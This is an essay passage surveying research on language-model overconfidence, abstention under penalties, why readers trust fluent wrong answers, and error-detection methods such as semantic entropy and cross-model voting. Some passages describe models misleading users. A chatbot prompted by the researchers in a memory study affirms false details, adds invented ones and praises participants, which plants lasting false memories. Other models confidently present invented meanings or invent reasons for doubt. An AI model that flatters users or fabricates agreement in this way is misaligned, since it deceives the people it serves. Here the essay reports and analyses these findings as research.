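The confidence a model reports also depends on how it is asked. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) first asked models how confident they were about a question, then asked for the answer separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made the models more sensitive to difficulty. The result fits the evidence that Gemma became more confident when it could see its own earlier answer.

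In ordinary use, people rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so they can judge it only by the model's tone. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and then invented "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as the meaning of PGGB. ChatGPT said the letters could mean different things, but then presented its own invention as one of the most common meanings. Its hedge was only about which meaning the user wanted, so it gave no warning that the meaning might not exist.

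### How post-training changes calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibrated token probabilities, but rewarding correct answers pushes it away from them. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are their real chances of being right. If the model answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time.

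Similarly, Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters prefer replies that sound sure, post-training may teach models to report more confidence than they should.

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is still OpenAI's 2023 finding that it did so in GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained to avoid hallucinations to be poorly calibrated in their statistical sense, but such a model could still give honest percentages when asked how likely its answers are to be correct. Less reliable token probabilities therefore don't necessarily make a model worse at expressing its confidence in other ways.

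Newer measurements confirm that finished models can be badly overconfident, but they don't compare these models with their pretrained versions. In some cases, more training seems to have improved calibration. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 probably had similar pretraining data, and they scored almost the same on LifeEval, 53.3% and 54.4%. R1's average confidence was 57.2%, compared with 63.7% for V3, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.1 points, compared with 12.4. This is one pair of models on one test, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training always harms calibration.

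### Four models and a stated penalty

A more direct test is whether models stop answering when the penalty for mistakes rises. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and skips those it isn't confident about.

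The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning a scoring rule, then repeated them with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. For simplicity, the prompts gave credit for saying "I don't know" instead of penalizing wrong answers. For example, if "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, as it should with a penalty of 3 points.

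They also tested a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it submitted the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. At a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the published scores also reveal how many answers were wrong. Without a stated rule, the approximate results were:

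| | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model.

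Stating the rule reversed that incentive. With no penalty, the instructions told the model to make its best guess, and the check selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. This raised every model's score by one or two points per hundred questions. The check also raised every score when there was a penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 18 to 30.

Knowing the rule helped the models even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 points per hundred questions to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

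A negative score also puts an upper limit on accuracy. If R is the share of right answers, W the share of wrong ones and L the penalty, the score is R − L × W. This is below zero only if R/(R + W), the accuracy on attempted questions, is below L/(1 + L). The models were told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% sure, but their answers were right less often than that.

Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. A model might instead estimate correctly how likely it is to be right but fail to act on that estimate. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it recorded answers but not stated confidence. Either way, the practical result is the same for a user who asks a model to answer only when it is sure.

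The check could make a large difference at higher stakes. With a penalty of 3 applied to the answers in the table, Gemini would score about −13 points per hundred questions without the check and +34 with it. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the test does not compare the models fairly. The paper lists GPT-5 among the models, but the notes to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2.

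*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) scored six models on how they divide their probability among right answers, wrong answers and abstention. All six scored below zero on half of the 12 benchmarks it adapted.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots five tasks in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In three of them, participants did a short practice round with feedback, then predicted how many questions they would get right in the main round. After the main round, which had no feedback, they estimated their score. This tested whether doing a task improves self-knowledge.

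One task was to identify 20 quick sketches, as in the game Pictionary. Another had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The average numbers of right answers were:

| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
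| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

In the sketch game, people's estimates improved and both chatbots' estimates got worse. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learned from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on.

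The trivia results are less favorable to people. After the game, they estimated that they had gotten fewer than 11 questions right, the number expected by chance. Both Claude models' estimates improved, ChatGPT's stayed about the same, and Gemini's got worse.

The third task had 30 questions about an unnamed university, with answers that nobody could look up. People got about 15.5 right and lowered their estimate of their score from 18.0 to 16.7, but the reduction in their average error could have been due to chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates became slightly more accurate, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash became less accurate.

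Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a press release about the study, reports that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations. That fits the sketch game, but in the trivia people adjusted in the wrong direction and two models in the right one. The safer conclusion is that neither people nor models reliably improve their expectations after doing a task.

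Averages can also make a group look better calibrated than its members are. In the trivia game, people's average prediction was nearly perfect because some people guessed far too high and others far too low. ChatGPT's average prediction was more than three questions too high, but its typical prediction missed by 3.4 questions, about the same as the typical person's 3.5. When Gemini predicted Oscar winners, its average estimate of its own score was exactly right, at 6.13 out of nine, but individual estimates still missed by 0.8.

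How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied more between tasks than between people and models. With the sketches, AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for all three groups. In the trivia game, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65. On the university questions, no group exceeded 0.58.

People and models can be equally overconfident on average without being wrong about the same things. Their errors matched only in the sketch game, where people and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. A misleading drawing can fool both people and models. In the trivia game, people's overconfidence on a question had almost no correlation with any model's.

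All the chatbots in this study were free versions from 2023 to early 2025. The researchers ran each one repeatedly, but 100 runs of one model are not comparable to 100 different people. The differences between models were also often larger than those between models and people.

### Recent error and abstention rates

Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. In the figures that Kalai and colleagues cite from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025), the error rate is the share of all questions that a model got wrong. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* also lists this rate for GPT-5-thinking and other OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. GPT-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong and left 5% unanswered,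 so its rate by this second measure would be about 89%.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved more than these scores suggest.

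The published figures make it possible to work out how the leading models divide their answers. The table puts them beside an older SimpleQA result, though the questions differ:

| | Test | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | SimpleQA, no web, 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | about 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

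Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but makes more than four times as many errors. By the company's definition, Fable's hallucination rate is about 69%, compared with 11% for Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October 2026, at 4%.

A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Before the October revision, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, but the model was not among the leaders in accuracy. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low rate either. In an even earlier edition, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy, with 57%, but its overall score of 20 implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on only 6%.

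Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 points and Carbon 59. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, and at a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130. Carbon would stay above zero at both penalties, which put all four models below zero on SimpleQA in February, though on different questions.

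## Why do readers miss confident wrong answers?

In ordinary use nobody marks a chatbot's answers right or wrong, so readers have to decide which ones to believe. They rely on habits learned from dealing with people, whose confidence is often a useful sign of what they know.

### How people judge an adviser

In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and assume that adviser knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

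People lose faith in a confident adviser when they learn that the confidence was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with fictional court cases in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Confident witnesses normally seem more credible than hesitant ones. But when participants learned that a witness had got a detail wrong, the witness lost more credibility if they had been sure of it, and an unsure witness could then seem more believable than a sure one. Someone who makes mistakes only where they had doubts apparently knows the limits of their own memory.

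This correction works only if someone discovers the error. The experimenters told participants which detail was wrong, but a person reading a chatbot's answer usually has to find that out alone.

### The cues a chatbot leaves out

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2024), surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. For example, people often slow down or say "um" when they are unsure, but a language model takes about as long to compute a token to which it assigns a probability of 30% as one to which it assigns 99%. A reasoning model may take longer on a hard question, but its finished answer can still read as smoothly as any other.

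Bad grammar and spelling can also be a warning, since a careless writer may have been careless with the facts. People who write well often know their subject too, because both take education and effort. But a model can write well without knowing the subject. It learns grammar from nearly every sentence in its training text, so it can write a grammatically flawless sentence about someone's birthday even if the date never appeared in that text.

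A track record is also less useful for judging a chatbot than for judging a person. A friend who gives good advice about cars probably knows about cars, but a chatbot answers questions on every subject, and getting capital cities right is weak evidence that it will get birthdays right. Developers can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, so the record may come from a different model.

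### Confidence that readers supply

When the usual cues are missing, people may assume confidence. In Colombatto and Fleming's *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and rated how confident each one seemed. They rated the AI systems as more confident even when the behaviour was identical. The researchers' preprint, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, describes seven pre-registered experiments, for which they published their plans before collecting the data.

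The difference appeared for visual decisions and general knowledge, but was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. A further experiment traced it to participants' existing beliefs about each agent's abilities. Participants also took fast answers as a sign of confidence, even when that wasn't justified, as Colombatto explains in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. A chatbot that always replies within seconds will therefore tend to seem sure of everything. Because participants judged decisions rather than reading explanations, these experiments don't show how much the wording of an answer adds to that impression.

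Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

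The results below are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers got hardly any of it. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The size of that overestimate isn't typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right.

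In a second experiment, the researchers instructed each model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 people who read these responses were more confident when the model sounded surer. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." A model can write an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the presence of an explanation is poor evidence that the answer is right.

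Fluency can also make up for errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes 2026 research at the university in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may have ignored both the errors and the style, or they may have marked the eloquent chatbot down for its errors and up by the same amount for its style. Either way, the ratings would not have helped anyone choose the more accurate chatbot.

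### Giving up "I don't know"

Access to a chatbot can also affect whether people answer a question at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

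The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. If its advice had been good, people would have been sensible to follow it and to answer "I don't know" less often.

They ran five experiments. In the first, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The second used wrong answers recorded earlier instead. The other three also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one of these three, participants also rated their confidence. Another repeated the payment rule with every question, and the last displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for a request.

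| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment reminders, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
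| Automatic advice, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The "no stakes" rows cover participants whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Over the last three experiments, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI 9.2%. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Using it only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know" couldn't have lowered the number they got right, so some must have accepted the model's wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. The model had instructions to answer briefly, so it didn't take a long explanation to persuade them.

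The payments amounted to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only above 50% confidence. In the experiment with confidence ratings, participants who had AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so by their own estimate most of their answers were worth the risk. Under this rule, they would have scored about −64 points per hundred questions, and people without AI about −13. Models also scored below zero on SimpleQA, under heavier penalties.

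Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's advice less often, and those with access to it got more questions right. None of the three experiments confirmed Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline questions. Stakes raised the share of declined questions by at most 9 percentage points, with or without AI, and the gap between the two groups remained large.

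People don't usually defer this much to advice from another person. They typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. Capraro told IBM that the participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgement rather than taking a second opinion. But the experiments had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so perhaps any specific answer to an obscure film question would have been hard to resist.

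### What this means for ordinary use

The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% measures the effect of advice that is almost always wrong, not how much AI harms accuracy in everyday life. Even on these film questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right, though all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle.

Suppose people follow correct advice 95% of the time, and still get 9.2% of questions right when the advice is wrong. If the model is right on a share q of the questions, their accuracy will be

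0.95q + 0.092(1 − q)

This exceeds the 27.5% that people scored alone once q is above about 21%, so a model doesn't have to be very reliable to raise their average score on questions this hard. But people will also be more confident in their remaining wrong answers, and will seldom say "I don't know" when they should.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right. They might decline even less, since they would have better reason to trust it. Other evidence suggests that people follow wrong answers from an AI that is sometimes right. Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were correct, and found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made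 people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They didn't give people the option of saying "I don't know", so their study doesn't show how often people would have declined.

### Why checking feels wasteful

*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that researchers often conflate doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Someone may doubt an answer and still use it without checking, because checking takes time and usually finds no error.

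Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reader doubts 15 of the wrong answers (30%) and 95 of the right ones (10%). Only 15 of the 110 doubts, about 14%, are justified, and the reader misses the other 35 errors. The example is invented but plausible. If doubted answers count as low confidence and the rest as high, the reader's AUROC is 0.60, about the same as that of the participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

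As the model improves, the same reader's doubts become less useful:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Justified doubts | Unjustified doubts | Share justified | Errors not doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 56% | 210 |
| 50 | 15 | 95 | 14% | 35 |
| 10 | 3 | 99 | 3% | 7 |

The reader is as good at spotting errors as before, but errors are now so rare that most of the doubts are unjustified, as in Fiedler's breast cancer example. A reader who looks up 102 doubtful answers and finds that 99 were right will probably start to ignore such doubts. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly suggests that people may stop checking once AI is accurate enough, and that the errors most likely to get past them are plausible ones, such as a believable citation or a mistake in a mostly correct summary.

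Checking less can be reasonable. If a check takes two minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour, checking a doubtful answer from the model with 50 errors per 1,000 answers saves about eight minutes on average (14% of 60). For the model with 10 errors, it saves less than two, so the check isn't worth making. But if the question is about a drug dose, an error could do far more harm than wasting an hour. Even answers that raise no suspicion may then deserve a check, since about 4% of them are wrong for the model with 50 errors (35 of 890). The consequences of an error are therefore a better guide to whether to check an answer than how doubtful the answer seems.

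Readers who don't check an answer also miss the evidence that would reduce their trust. The participants in Tenney and colleagues' study could trust an overconfident witness less because they had learned of the witness's mistake. Someone who never learns that a chatbot's answer was wrong will remember it as another correct answer.

### Errors that stay with the reader

The models in the repetition experiment corrected their mistakes in new conversations, but people can carry a chatbot's mistake away with them.

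*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people who watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Some participants then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

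Participants answered these questions in a written survey, to a chatbot that followed a script, or to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. If a participant confirmed the camera, it called the answer correct, suggested that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group skipped the interview. All the participants then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The percentages below are the share of the five false details that people remembered as true:

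| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

A week later, people still had the false memories the language model had given them, and remained more confident in them than the control group was in its own. But the control group's false memories had nearly doubled, so the difference between the groups' rates of false memory fell from about 26 percentage points to 16.

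The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the written survey, so the main problem was apparently the model's agreement and invented detail rather than the chatbot format. Since the researchers told the model to behave this way, the experiment shows the effect a very sycophantic interviewer can have, not how often ordinary chatbots create false memories.

People can also pick up a bias from an AI without acquiring a false memory. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked people to decide whether images of tissue showed a made-up disease. Some of them had help from an AI that consistently misdiagnosed one kind of image. These participants repeated its mistake and kept making it after the AI's help ended.

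In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an algorithm and back. People judged whether groups of 12 faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, slightly too often. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with the algorithm, their own "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. They answered before seeing the algorithm's judgement of each group, so they weren't simply copying it.

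In another of their experiments, people looked at pictures of financial managers in which the image generator Stable Diffusion had overrepresented white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a white man when asked who in a set of photographs was probably a financial manager. The stereotype had passed from the training data to the pictures and then to the people who saw them.

Learning from a biased teacher could have similar effects, though a popular model can give the same biased answer to millions of people rather than one class. Participants knew little beforehand about the disease or the average mood of the 12 faces, so people may resist an AI's bias better on familiar subjects.

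### What helps readers

A warning can help readers notice wrong answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. When warned, people rated the hallucinated answers as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of the genuine ones. In the example with 50 wrong answers, if readers doubted 60% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, and still doubted 10% of the right ones, the share of justified doubts would rise from 14% to 24%, so most doubts would still be false alarms. People who see the same warning under every chat may also stop reading it.

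Expressed uncertainty helps readers if it matches the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment, keeping only the cases where the tone matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that consistently matched its tone to its confidence.

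Simply telling a model to sound unsure doesn't achieve this. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 that instruction for a physics question it had answered correctly, it invented a bad reason for doubt: two carts that had stuck together after a collision might be moving in different directions. A reader who took the hedge seriously would have trusted a correct answer less.

Matching the tone to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of the model's accuracy, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about a question with four options, and each of the other three options has a 20% chance. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer, even though it is probably wrong. Knowing how much to doubt the model is useful to someone who can decline to answer, look the answer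 up or work it out.

The readers in this study had little specialist knowledge. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Expertise gives people something to compare an answer with, but it doesn't fully protect them from accepting wrong ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

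## Which checks catch these errors, and which errors get through?

Even experienced radiologists accept some wrong suggestions, so developers also use automatic checks that don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. They can ask the model again, ask a different model, examine the model's internal activity or compare the answer with a source. The first two checks vary the random draw and the model, respectively, and each misses an error that the new answer repeats.

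### Measuring disagreement

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The software draws several answers, ten in the original experiments, and sorts them into groups. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. Another language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, judges whether one answer implies another. In the simplest version, the last step is to compute the entropy from the size of the groups:

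H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the answers in one group. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong. A developer chooses a threshold, and the system abstains or warns the user when the entropy exceeds it.

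Grouping answers by meaning improved the detection of wrong answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. But when Llama 2 dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service sometimes to "1 October 1998" and sometimes to "1998", the method counted this as disagreement, although both answers were right.

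Those models date from 2023. More recent work has changed the grouping and tested the method more widely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* lets an answer belong partly to several groups and uses an adjustable setting to control how much rare meanings count. It reports more stable estimates from small numbers of answers. Ten identical answers still score zero, because the softer grouping has no differences to measure.

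Semantic entropy works much better on some questions than on others. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 on trivia and 0.702 on medical questions. In *BEACON* (2026), it scores 0.595, while the best run of a new method that combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy, scores 0.825. The developers of the new method also built that test, so the size of the gap may differ on other questions. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness varied with the task and the model that wrote the answers.

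### Errors that never vary

A check that looks for disagreement between repeated answers should catch arbitrary errors, such as invented birthdays, and miss consistent ones, such as myths from the training text. *Too Consistent to Detect* confirms this for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on those that were the same in every draw. Scores near or below 0.5 are expected because an unvarying wrong answer has the lowest possible entropy, so it can never look more suspect than a right one.

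On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A filter that checks whether answers agree will therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

Taking a majority vote can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of draws and the same wrong answer on the other 60%, the majority of three draws is right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier evidence that voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions in this way.

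Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's answers are wrong when they all agree. They had Qwen3-8B answer each question on a medical exam eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a harder test for specialists, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Counting votes can't separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones, because each received all eight votes.

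They then checked whether the model's explanations disagreed. A model that has learned why an answer is right should give compatible explanations each time, whereas one that has learned only a misconception may give a new justification each time. Checking whether the conclusions of the eight explanations implied one another gave an AUROC of 0.587, only slightly better than chance. A misconception can come with a standard justification that the model has also learned.

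### Asking a different model

A second model used to check the first may share its misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

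Tempting wrong options explain part of this, since two unrelated models will agree on a distractor that nearly everybody falls for. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore compared each pair's agreement with the level expected from 36 other models' answers to the same questions. They also measured how similar two models were by compressing together their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, since shared patterns compress better. On a scale where 0 means no more shared error than expected and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed the shared error (0.141 against 0.139).

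The best models of 2026 share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. On 400 pairs of replies, the results were:

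| | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel's errors were the most independent, but the majority vote of the three strongest models was still the most accurate.

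Part of the correlation among the strongest models could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge errs independently on 4% of the pairs. Good judges will all appear to fail on the mislabelled pairs, so their measured accuracy will be about 92% and their measured correlation about 0.46, even though they share no misconceptions. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among their small models, but those models made so many errors that a few bad labels would have little effect on it.

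Evidence from other work is mixed on whether polling several models helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

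Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports the opposite for mathematics. Qwen3-235B attempted each of 30 competition problems twelve times. A majority vote among its attempts picked the right answer to 11 problems. Choosing the attempt that agreed with a panel of different models picked the right answer to 17, which were all the problems that any attempt had solved. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, but that result is hard to interpret because every method scored between 26% and 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

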